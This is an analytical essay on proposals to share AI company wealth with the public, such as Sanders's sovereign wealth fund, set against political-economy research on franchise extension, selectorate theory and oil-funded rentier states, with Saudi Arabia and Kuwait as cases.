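A government that profits from AI companies may not want to regulate them. Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that public ownership would encourage the government to relax rules, tolerate the exploitation of workers and suppress competition. If the chipmaker Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake in it would double, so the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible, just as private investors do.

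If a new safety rule reduced the value of all the covered companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payment would fall by about $102 a person. A fund with 5% of the shares would lose $70 billion, or about $10 a person each year. The larger fund creates a much stronger reason to oppose the rule, but it would also give the commissioners votes that they could use for safety. A 5% fund without votes would create a smaller conflict of interest, but it would have no votes to counter that conflict.

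Prospect suggests that the conflict may be part of what attracts Altman. Five per cent might be worth giving up if it protects the company from strict regulation or persuades Washington to ban Chinese competitors. This is a guess about Altman's motives, but a company would have that incentive whatever its chief executive intended.

The fund also faces an objection from the left. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* calls the fund's assets profitable "but toxic", because the public's payments would depend on companies that displace workers and use a lot of fossil fuel.

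Sanders and Schneier would share the money through taxes, such as a tax on the energy data centres use. To influence the technology itself, they want governments to build public AI models that compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model. They admit it does not seriously compete with the best private models on performance, so it probably puts little pressure on them so far.

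Taxes don't remove the conflict of interest either. A government that funds payments by taxing data-centre energy use will collect less if data centres use less energy. Sanders and Schneier say that Norway's reliance on oil companies has held back its climate policy, but Norway taxes those companies heavily as well as investing in them, so its experience doesn't show that shares are worse than taxes. Owning shares does add to the conflict, because they lose value as soon as investors expect lower profits, while tax revenue falls only when profits do.

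### Why not just tax the profits?

The public already gets a share of company profits through corporate tax. The federal rate is 21%, so the government takes $21 of every $100 of taxable profit and leaves $79 for shareholders. A fund with half the shares would have a claim to $39.50 of that, which would bring the public's total claim to $60.50, as much as a 60.5% tax would raise. A fund with 5% of the shares would have a claim to $3.95, which would bring the total to the equivalent of a tax rate just under 25%. In terms of money, the 5% plan is similar to raising corporate tax by four percentage points for a few companies.

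Anthropic's Dario Amodei also suggested taxes in a June essay that Roll Call quotes. If AI permanently reduced demand for labour, he wrote, governments could fund a UBI by taxing the companies involved or raising taxes on capital gains. He named accounts that give everyone some capital as another option.

The comparison with corporate tax works best for a mature company with steady profits. A company that spends everything on growth may owe little tax for years while its share price climbs. A fund that holds its shares gains from that increase.

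Bearer-Friend and Polcz see the vote as the main advantage of shares, because a cash tax cannot provide one. They point out that governments do not have to collect taxes in money. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. They argue that Congress could likewise collect shares and give the public a voice inside the companies.

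They also warn against negotiating for the shares. A deal between Trump and Altman would probably give the government non-voting shares or a contract for part of the revenue, and this administration or a later one could cancel it. They suspect that the companies would want weaker regulation in return. A law would set the same public terms for every company. They are likely right that negotiated terms would be worse for the public, since the government gave up most of its say when it negotiated with Intel. But a later Congress could repeal a law too, and a president who controls the commission could ask it for favours just as easily.

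The strongest case against taking half the shares is that it could discourage investment. The Hoover essay notes that oil is in the ground whoever owns it, whereas the value of AI depends on companies continuing to innovate. Sanders calls his tax one-time, and a surprise tax on existing shares would harm future investment less than a permanent tax would. But the bill would also require companies to give the fund one share for every new share they sold to investors or gave to employees.

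For example, a company might be worth $100 billion, with half owned by the fund and half by private shareholders. If it sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for computers, it is then worth $110 billion. The new investors own $10 billion of this, and the fund still owns half, or $55 billion. That leaves the original private shareholders with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. They have lost $5 billion, and the fund has gained the same amount without paying anything.

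Many companies would respond by borrowing instead of selling shares, or by paying staff more in cash. A start-up would lose half its shares once it reached $200 million in annual receipts, so it might stop growing or sell itself to a larger company first. Congress could reduce these effects by dropping the tax on new issues, but then the fund's 50% would shrink each time a company raised money by selling shares.

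### What do Americans want?

A majority of American adults seem to support Sanders's idea. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled a nationally representative sample of 1,690 of them. According to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026), 69% supported transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a publicly controlled fund, and 64% still did when the question named Sanders. Verasight's own summary (2026) puts support at 81% among people under 30, and at 48% among Republicans when the question named him.

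People who approve of a policy in a survey may not care much about it. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* gives question wording as one reason for caution. Earlier in June, the same pollster asked adults to tick every idea on a list that they "would ask your state or federal policymakers to adopt to address AI". Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) shows that the most popular idea was taxing AI companies to fund a dividend, but only 39.9% ticked it. The two questions describe different policies, so wording alone does not explain the gap.

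Wanting some of the money is also different from wanting the government to vote the shares. In another national survey, *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, JUST Capital asked only about financial benefit. Tilo reports that 81% of the 1,690 adults in the larger Verasight poll wanted the federal government to have authority to block risky AI systems, a power it could have without owning shares. Only 30% said they trusted the government more than leading AI developers to judge whether a model is safe to release.

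## Can a promise to share last when the recipients have no power?

A later Congress could repeal Senator Sanders's fund, and the board that pays Ana can cancel her dividend at any meeting. Suppose the board promised her $10,000 a year for life because its workers were threatening to strike. Once the threat had passed, the board could save $10,000 a year by no longer paying her. Ana can foresee this, so she has little reason to believe the promise, even if the directors mean it when they make it.

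This is a commitment problem. People do not believe a promise when whoever makes it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. The problem can also hurt the side that makes the promise. A board that is willing to pay to avoid a strike may face one anyway, because nobody believes the payments will continue.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this problem to explain why European elites gave poorer men the vote. The poor could threaten revolution only at certain moments, so they would not trust an offer of money that the elite could withdraw once the threat had passed. The vote gave them a way to keep the money coming. Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed this work in its background paper for the award.

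### Why an offer of money can fail

In the model, a rich minority governs and the poor majority cannot vote. In most years the poor are too disorganised to rebel, but occasionally an event such as a slump or a lost war makes a successful revolt possible. A revolt would destroy part of the economy, but the poor would take what was left. The rich move first and can offer the poor money, the vote or nothing.

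A simplified version shows when money alone is enough to prevent a revolt. Each poor person earns y a year, and would get r a year after a revolt. The elite can transfer at most T a year to each poor person, because people would hide their income from heavier taxes. Revolt threatens in any given year with probability q, and the elite pays only in those years. A dollar next year is worth b dollars today.

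If the poor accept the money, they get y + T this year and an average of y + qT in each later year. If they revolt, they get r every year. Adding up all the years, transfers alone prevent a revolt if

T(1 − b + bq) ≥ r − y

Suppose that y is $10,000, r is $16,000, T is $10,000 and b is 0.9. In today's money, revolting is then worth $160,000 to each poor person, and accepting transfers is worth $110,000 plus $90,000 times q. Accepting is worth at least as much as revolting only if q is at least 0.56, so there must be a threat of revolt in more than half of all years.

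| Chance of a threat each year | Value of accepting transfers | Value of revolting | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $182,000 | $160,000 | Pays in threatening years |
| 10% | $119,000 | $160,000 | Gives the poor the vote |
| Zero | No offer | No chance to revolt | Nothing |

The vote works because the poor are a majority. With it, they would set taxes in quiet years as well as dangerous ones, and would receive $20,000 every year, payments worth $200,000 in total today.

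Oddly, this means the poor can end up with more when they can threaten the elite less often. If they can threaten it in eight years out of ten, they get money but no vote. The elite would need to pay only about $7,300 in each of those years, which is less than the maximum and averages around $5,900 a year. If they can threaten it in only one year out of ten, they eventually get the vote, because the elite has no other way to convince them that it will keep sharing, and they then get $10,000 every year. But they get nothing if they never have a real opportunity to revolt.

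Transfers are less likely to prevent a revolt when inequality is higher, because the poor would gain more by seizing the wealth of the rich. If r rose to $18,000, there would have to be a threat of revolt in about 78% of years for transfers to be enough to prevent one. If r rose above $20,000, the poor would revolt even if the elite offered them the vote.

The elite may also try to stall. In the example, if the poor expected to get the vote at the next threat, they would accept money for now whenever q was above about 0.11. But the elite would have the same reason to stall next time, so the poor might be wrong to expect the vote then. When q is between 0.11 and 0.56, the outcome is therefore less certain than the table suggests.

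*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the formal statement of their result. The general prediction doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing choice, though. In the model in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017), the elite can choose any degree of representation, and still offers less of it when threats are more frequent.

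The elite could also put down a revolt by force. Robinson and Acemoglu (2005) argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* that elites may have to create democracy when repression costs enough and people do not believe their promises. In the example, granting the vote costs the elite $100,000 per poor person in today's money. If revolt threatened in 10% of years and the elite put it down each time, repression would be cheaper than granting the vote if each episode cost less than about $52,600 per poor person. AI could change several of these quantities, including the cost of repression.

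### Can an elite keep its promise without giving up power?

An elite might build a reputation for paying. In an appendix to their 2000 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson consider an elite that pays the poor something even in years without a threat of revolt. If the elite stops these payments, the poor refuse money the next time they can threaten a revolt, and they revolt unless they get the vote.

Suppose revolt threatens in 20% of years, and each dollar the poor receive costs the elite a dollar. The elite would have to pay each poor person about $4,400 in quiet years and $10,000 in threatening ones. Starting from a quiet year, continuing these payments would cost the elite about $54,400 in today's money. The elite would keep paying, because stopping would save money at first but force it to concede the vote at the next threat, for an expected total cost of about $64,300.

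If revolt threatened in only 10% of years, the punishment would usually be so far off that the elite would do better to stop sharing. In this example, reputation lowers the minimum value of q from 0.56 to about 0.14. A promise can therefore last when the recipients have no vote, but only if they can still punish the elite reasonably often.

Another option is to hand over assets once, so there is no later payment to withhold. Acemoglu and Robinson point to land reform in South Korea and Taiwan, where governments feared that communism would spread from mainland China. In 1949 South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land. Both countries became relatively equal but did not become democracies until much later. In their model, a transfer like this can permanently reduce the threat of revolt if it gives poor people enough wealth to save and invest on their own.

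A farmer who owns land still depends on the government not taking it back. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) gives one reason a ruling elite might respect other people's property without sharing control: people who expect the elite to seize their investments will not invest, and the elite loses the benefits. Giving property rights to more people also gives the elite more reason to provide public goods, even for those who still have no such rights. But this reasoning applies only if the elite wants people to invest. The elite has less reason not to take money from someone who lives on a dividend and invests nothing.

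The vote is not a perfect guarantee either. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take it back, because excluding people becomes difficult once they have the vote and have formed parties. But in 1850, two years after France introduced universal male suffrage, a law took the vote from 2.8 million men. Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851. The vote makes a promise harder to break, but how much harder depends on what voters can do if someone tries to take the vote away.

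### Did elites share power because they feared revolt?

Acemoglu and Robinson find support for their theory in the timing of reform. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The 1832 reform followed years of riots, and the 1867 reform came a year after a riot in London's Hyde Park. Sweden's conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918, during an economic crisis and soon after the Russian Revolution.

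Germany had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, so its rulers faced a more constant threat than Britain's or France's. They created a welfare state and kept control of the government. All men over 25 could elect a parliament, but it could not appoint ministers. Full democracy came in 1919, after Germany lost the First World War. This fits the model's prediction, though a single country could fit it for other reasons.

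The evidence from 1832 is weaker. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, who told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting the evidence.

The 1832 act also gave the vote to too few people to fit the basic model. Aidt and Franck (2015) report in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* that it increased the electorate from 2–3% to 4–6% of the English population. In the basic model, a reform like this is useless as a promise to the poor because they remain outvoted. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model could explain gradual reform. Their theory fits the 1867 reform better, because it made workers the majority of voters in every urban constituency.

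Elites may have had other reasons to share power. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* divides theories of voting reform into two broad groups. In one, elites give people the vote to avoid something worse. In the other, they do so because they need more people to contribute to public projects, much as a company may sell voting shares to raise money.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that much of the British elite stood to gain from letting more people vote. When few people could vote, politicians won elections by giving private favours to swing voters. Members of the elite who weren't swing voters got little from this system. A larger electorate would be too expensive to win over with favours, so politicians would have to compete by offering public services.

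Those services had become more valuable as cities grew. In the 1830s, life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities was only 29. Cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones, so wealthy voters also needed sewers and clean water. Between 1790 and 1890, local government's share of public spending rose from 17% to 41%, and much of the extra money went on public health.

Welfare spending, by contrast, fell from a peak of 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This is a problem for the theory that the vote was a promise to redistribute. Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that most of the poor could not yet vote, and that redistribution came later. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Lizzeri and Persico argue that a majority of the elite could have favoured reform even without a threat, though they don't deny that unrest contributed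 to it.

In *Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell and Samuels focus on groups that were becoming richer but had no political power, rather than on the poor. They argue that these groups wanted a say in government to protect their property, which an autocratic government threatens more than poor voters do. They predict that democracy is more likely when income inequality is high, because newly rich groups then have more to protect.

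If this is right, sharing wealth could create demands for power, because people who receive valuable AI shares would have a reason to want protection against the company or government that could take the shares back. But they might want that protection only for themselves. Many British property owners feared what poorer voters would do, and the politician Lord Elcho warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

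In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) doubts that deliberate choice explains as much as these theories suggest. He argues that many autocrats lost power through their own errors, such as misjudging how much opposition they faced. A ruler might therefore lose control after offering a concession meant to preserve it. Such errors make history a less reliable guide to what a careful ruler would do.

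### Did mass war make the rich pay?

Governments also needed ordinary people to fight. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that mass wars did more than the vote to raise taxes on high incomes and fortunes. When governments conscripted millions of men, many people thought it fair to "conscript" wealth as well, especially if its owners stayed at home and profited from the war.

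French voters had the formal power to tax high incomes long before the country did so heavily. France had universal male suffrage for decades before it adopted a national income tax in 1914, with an initial top rate of 2%. The top rate became high only after the First World War, and by 1920 it was 50%.

The vote still seems to have mattered. Britain introduced state pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance before the First World War. Sweden did not fight in the war, but according to figures Acemoglu and Robinson cite, it went from no redistribution before 1920 to a sharp increase after it became a democracy. War may explain very high taxes on the rich better than it explains the beginnings of the welfare state.

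Treisman lists a theory in which elites offer democracy to motivate citizens to fight foreign attackers. Under this theory, citizens have leverage even without threatening to overthrow the elite, because they can fight badly or refuse to fight. That leverage lasts only as long as the government needs large armies.

### Do the historical tests support the theory?

The threat of revolution is hard to measure because a successful reform prevents the revolution. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) instead looked at revolutions in other countries, which could inspire opponents at home and frighten rulers. In European countries between 1820 and 1938, one extra revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a major voting reform. For a country with a 10% chance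 of reform, this would mean a chance of about 16%.

Countries that were already close to reform might also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad. Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, inequality, war and other factors. They estimate that unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. This makes it fairly likely that fear of revolution had some effect. They also found some evidence that war led to voting reform.

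Aidt and Franck tested the theory within England. Farm labourers rioted in 1830 and 1831, in what became known as the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck counted how many of the 2,818 riots happened within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Pro-reform politicians gained more seats in the 1831 election where more riots had happened nearby. In the most cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gain. In estimates using other methods, they explain all of it.

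But the labourers who rioted did not get the vote in 1832. Existing voters responded to the riots by supporting a reform that mainly helped people with property. The riots show that people without power can bring about change, but that the change may not benefit them.

Factors other than fear also influenced politicians. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831, which passed by 302 votes to 301. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform were important. Some members also had a political interest in reform, especially those whose constituencies were in counties that would gain seats.

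These studies support the idea that threats can lead to reform, but they don't test why elites offered the vote instead of money. Aidt and Jensen deliberately leave transfers out of their model. Acemoglu and Robinson's more distinctive prediction is that the more often people threaten the elite, the less representation they will get.

Dower and colleagues tested this in the Russian Empire. In 1864 the government created elected district assemblies called *zemstva*, which could raise taxes and pay for schools and health care. It set the peasants' share of seats in each of 365 districts, and these shares varied widely. The researchers compared them with peasant unrest between 1851 and 1863.

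Peasants got fewer seats where there had been more unrest. In an otherwise typical district, moving from relatively low to relatively high unrest reduced their estimated share of seats from 48.3% to 38.5%. A simple comparison gives a drop of only about one percentage point. The larger estimate uses the earlier extent of serfdom to correct for patchy records of unrest, so it is reliable only if serfdom affected the allocation of seats solely through unrest. A second method, based on religious divisions, gave broadly similar results.

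The next part of the study counts against the theory. If peasants without an assembly had to rely on threats, unrest should have increased spending on them more than it did in districts with assemblies. Dower and colleagues looked at the growth of rural schools and found the opposite. Officials may simply have feared giving seats to peasants who had already rebelled. In one turbulent district, they reserved more seats for landowning nobles than there were nobles eligible to fill them.

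There is fairly good evidence that unrest can hasten reform, but much weaker evidence that elites extended the vote to make their promises believable. The commitment problem could still be real even if nineteenth-century rulers did not respond to it as the model predicts. Some may have preferred to risk a revolt, and others may not have cared whether the poor believed them.

### Whom does a ruler need to pay?

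The models so far mostly treat the elite as a single group, but a ruler usually has to worry about allies as well as the public. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) notes that insiders remove dictators often enough, through coups and other means, to suggest that a dictator's main threat comes from within the regime.

Selectorate theory starts from this problem. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and their co-authors set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few hundred generals and officials. In a simple two-candidate election, the selectorate is all the voters and the winning coalition is just over half of them.

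Leaders can pay their winning coalition privately, with money, jobs or contracts, or they can provide public goods that everyone enjoys. Suppose a country has 10 million people and its leader has $1 billion to spend. The leader could spend it all on a health service worth $200 to each person. If the coalition had 1,000 people, the leader could give each of them $1 million, which they would prefer. If it had 6 million, each would get only $167, so they would prefer the health service.

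In this example, private payments are the better way to keep the support of a coalition with fewer than 5 million members. The health service would produce $2 billion of benefits for $1 billion, but a leader with a coalition that small would have no political reason to provide it. Lizzeri and Persico's argument about British voting reform relies on similar arithmetic, since a larger electorate made private favours less effective.

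A large selectorate also lets the leader pay supporters less. If a million party members could each replace any of the 1,000 supporters, a supporter who helped a rival take power might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a place in the new coalition. Supporters would therefore stay loyal for much less than $1 million each, and the leader could keep the difference.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that governments with larger coalitions generally provided more public goods. But large coalitions and democracy usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the results did not hold with a better control for democracy. The argument about costs is still useful, even if coalition size explains less than the theory implies.

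It also applies to companies. At Anthropic, four co-founders are enough to win a general vote, so the formal winning coalition for those decisions is small. In practice, the company also needs the support of its staff, investors and suppliers, as OpenAI's board discovered when it dismissed Sam Altman. Ana belongs to neither group. The company might pay her to improve its reputation or avoid regulation, but its leaders would not lose their jobs just because she was unhappy with the amount.

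Ben is in the selectorate because he can vote for directors, and he is in the winning coalition when his side wins. He has more protection than Ana, but a board that needed only 51% of the votes could still cut payments to the other 49% if its rules allowed unequal payments. The usual rule of equal dividends within a class of shares would prevent this, because the board could not cut Ben's payment without also cutting its supporters' payments.

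A ruler who depends on a small coalition needs money to pay its members. If the money comes from taxes, the ruler needs people to work and earn, and may have to provide schools, roads and some security even if those people have no vote. If it comes from oil, the ruler can collect much of it without the public's cooperation.

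## Did oil money buy off demands for democracy?

Oil lets a ruler pay the public instead of taxing it. Since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies than dictatorships without it. It is less clear that payments to the public explain this, because oil money also paid for soldiers and police, and some oil-rich rulers gave ordinary people almost nothing.

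### What is a rentier state?

In economics, a rent is income well above the cost of producing something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used the term "rentier state" for a government that receives large rents from foreigners. Mahdavy was mostly interested in economic development, but according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he ended the essay by noting that a government with no need to tax its citizens is more independent of them and has more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

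Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed this into a theory in their 1987 book *The Rentier State*. Beblawi added two conditions to Mahdavy's definition: the rent goes directly to the state, and only a few people work to produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. Other scholars summed up the politics as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American colonists' slogan.

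Beblawi's conditions exclude most farm exports. A country that sells coffee also earns money from foreigners, but thousands of farmers grow the coffee and are paid first, so the government has to collect its share from them. An offshore oil field, by contrast, may need only a few hundred workers, many of them foreign.

The early evidence came mostly from the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, with or without oil. Even there, the political scientist John Waterbury disputed the argument about taxes, pointing out that heavy taxation in the region had often led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

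### How could oil protect a dictator?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the theory using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic) and checked whether the country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, income, other mineral exports, Muslim population and membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

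The later score was about 0.35 points lower for every extra 10% of GDP that came from fuel exports. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. The predicted drop was larger in poor countries. A country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its income per person had been $800, but 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. Farm exports had no such effect, which is what Beblawi's definition would suggest.

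Ross then tested three mechanisms that might explain why oil is bad for democracy. If low taxes explain the effect, for example, it should shrink once the analysis accounts for taxes.

**Low taxes and high spending.** Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic a year later. Accounting for this reduced the effect of oil on democracy by 17%. But the link with taxes faded after two or three years, so people seem to react to a tax rise quickly or not at all. Governments that spent more tended to be less democratic, and accounting for spending reduced the effect of oil by 7%. Ross also suspected that rich governments prevent independent groups from forming by absorbing or replacing them. He had no direct measure of this, and accounting for the size of government did not change the effect of oil.

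Citizens of oil states may want democracy as much as anyone else but face repression by a better-funded army. Oil exporters did spend more on their militaries, and accounting for this reduced the effect of oil on democracy by 6%. But they did not have significantly more soldiers, and ethnic tension did not seem to explain the extra spending.

One possible explanation for oil's effect on democracy is a lack of modernisation. In many countries, growth moves people into factories and offices, where they gain skills and bargaining power, but oil can make a country rich without this change. Three of Ross's four measures of industrial and service work were associated with more democracy, while education, life expectancy and urbanisation made no clear difference. Data on jobs were available for only about 75 countries, and oil had no clear effect on democracy in that group, so there was little effect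 for jobs to explain.

Even the best-supported mechanism, low taxes, therefore accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. Ross called these results suggestive, partly because the countries with good data were richer and more democratic than the rest. Later evidence adds support for the tax argument. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) cites surveys from 15 African countries in which higher resource rents were associated with weaker perceived tax enforcement and less demand for democracy.

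### Does oil really make dictatorships last?

In a 2001 footnote, Ross reported that the link between oil and democracy was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. This was a serious problem for his argument, because the comparison removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its colonial history. Saudi Arabia, for example, has oil and no democracy, but it was a monarchy before it had oil.

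Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection central in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, they found only eight where more resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy. In 19 it went with more democracy, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. Their broader statistical tests, which covered 163 countries, also found no general harm to democracy.

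Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and made two main criticisms. First, many oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratised much more. Studying only the oil states is like testing a drug without a control group. If untreated patients recover faster than treated ones, the drug may be doing harm even though everyone is getting better.

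Second, most of the two centuries in the data provide little evidence about oil's effects. No country produced even $100 of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, until 1918. For decades after that, a few Western companies kept most of the rent. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the industry, most often between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, it should have started to do so around then.

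Their simplest comparison gives the chance that a country would become democratic in any one year:

| Period | Oil income that counts as "with oil" | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | Over $100 per person | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | Over $100 per person | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1940–1980 | Over $500 per person | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | Over $500 per person | 3.51% | 0.74% |

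At the later rates, a dictatorship without oil would have had about a 56% chance of becoming democratic within 22 years. The chance would have been about 29% for one with more than $100 of oil income per person, and about 15% for one with more than $500.

Andersen and Ross also found an effect after 1980 when they compared countries with themselves, as Haber and Menaldo had wanted. The size of the effect depends a lot on when they assume the change happened. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by about one point out of 100 over five years if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They admit they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, so governments would have had more money even under the old contracts.

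Most other studies find that oil is bad for democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link overall, but it varied a good deal between regions and types of institutions. Combining studies reduces the influence of any one odd result, although it can't remove an error that most of them share.

Smith and Waldner think there is such an error. They argue that oil harms democracy almost only in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the smallest of these are misleading cases. Kuwait or Qatar might not have survived as a separate country without oil. Larger neighbours could have absorbed similar sheikhdoms that had no oil. The data would then include small oil monarchies that lasted, but no small monarchies without oil to compare them with. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find that oil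 harms democracy in general.

Latin America also fits the general claim badly. Venezuela was a democracy for decades while it lived on oil, and Mexico became one around 2000. The political scientist Thad Dunning's explanation follows from the commitment problem. Where inequality is high, the rich fear that poor voters will take their property. If the government can pay for schools and pensions with oil money, the rich have less reason to fear elections or resist them.

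Oil probably helped many dictators survive after 1980, but its effect probably wasn't the same everywhere. According to Andersen and Ross, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. These studies also don't show whether rulers survived because they shared the money or because they spent it on their own security, and the Gulf monarchies did both.

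### Saudi Arabia: payments, then taxes

In early 2011, protesters forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia responded with benefits worth about $37 billion in February and about $93 billion more in March. The two packages equaled almost a fifth of the country's yearly GDP, or nearly $7,000 for each Saudi citizen, though the spending would take years. State employees got raises and bonuses, unemployed people got a monthly benefit, and the government promised to build 500,000 homes. The money also paid for 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which ran the police.

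There was no mass uprising, but the payments may have done little to prevent one. Activists had called a "day of rage" for 11 March. The government banned demonstrations beforehand and filled Riyadh with police, and hardly anyone came. The king announced the larger package a week later, so it cannot explain why that protest failed. In the Eastern Province, where many of the country's Shia minority live, protests continued after both packages, and security forces killed a number of protesters.

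Neighbouring Bahrain had less oil money to spend. Its king promised every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, three days before large protests began in February 2011. The protests continued into March, when Saudi troops arrived to support the government while it crushed them. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, argue that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict but handing over a small share can trigger it. Bahrain is consistent with this, although the protesters also had complaints that money would not have settled, including discrimination against the Shia majority.

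The price of oil fell from over $110 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. In September 2016 the Saudi government cut ministers' salaries by 20% and cancelled or suspended many of the bonuses and allowances that state employees relied on. Most working Saudis had state jobs, so the cuts affected much of the country. In April 2017, people on social media called for protests in several cities. The government restored the allowances the day after the protests were due. Officials said the budget had improved.

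Something similar happened in January 2018, when Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value-added tax (VAT) and raised fuel prices. Within days, the king ordered an extra 1,000 riyals ($267) a month for state employees for a year. The government later renewed the payment but ended it in June 2020, after oil prices collapsed in the pandemic. In July it tripled VAT to 15%. A state employee who bought taxable goods worth 10,000 riyals a month before tax would have been 2,000 riyals a month worse off, half from the lost allowance and half from the higher tax.

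These events suggest that Saudis had some leverage even without a vote, since the government twice softened cuts that affected its own employees. But it gave taxpayers no more say, at least in the first few years. The king still appointed all 150 members of the Consultative Council, which advises on laws, and the authorities arrested clerics, business leaders and women's rights activists in 2017 and 2018. Over the same period, the rulers offered social freedoms in place of some of the money, letting women drive and reopening cinemas, which many younger Saudis welcomed.

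Governments may also be able to reduce opposition by choosing which benefits to cut. In survey experiments in Qatar, *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked citizens to choose between different subsidies and kinds of public spending, and found a clear order of priorities. A ruler who knows that order can start with the benefits people will miss least.

### Kuwait: payments and a parliament

Kuwait's citizens had generous benefits and an elected parliament for most of the past six decades. They paid no income tax, and the state gave them free health care and education, cheap electricity and housing loans. Roughly four in five working Kuwaitis had government jobs. In 2011 the emir also gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and 14 months of free basic food.

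Before oil, Kuwait's rulers had needed money from the merchants, who expected a say in return. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. This fits rentier state theory well. But Kuwait adopted a parliamentary system in 1962, after it had become rich from oil, which fits the theory much less well. Kuwait banned political parties, but TRT World's *Kuwait's Parliament dissolved again, new polls in coming months* notes that its legislature had more influence than those of other Gulf monarchies.

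Members of Kuwait's parliament could question ministers and vote to remove them, but the emir appointed the prime minister. Members used these powers to investigate corruption and resist cuts to benefits, and many campaigned for higher state salaries or for the government to pay off citizens' debts. Until 2024, a Kuwaiti citizen was somewhere between Ana and Ben, because voters could not replace the people who ran the country but could elect members who made the payments hard to cut.

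Kuwaitis also protested despite the money. In November 2011, the same year as the emir's gift, protesters broke into the parliament building and demanded that the prime minister resign over corruption allegations. He resigned less than two weeks later.

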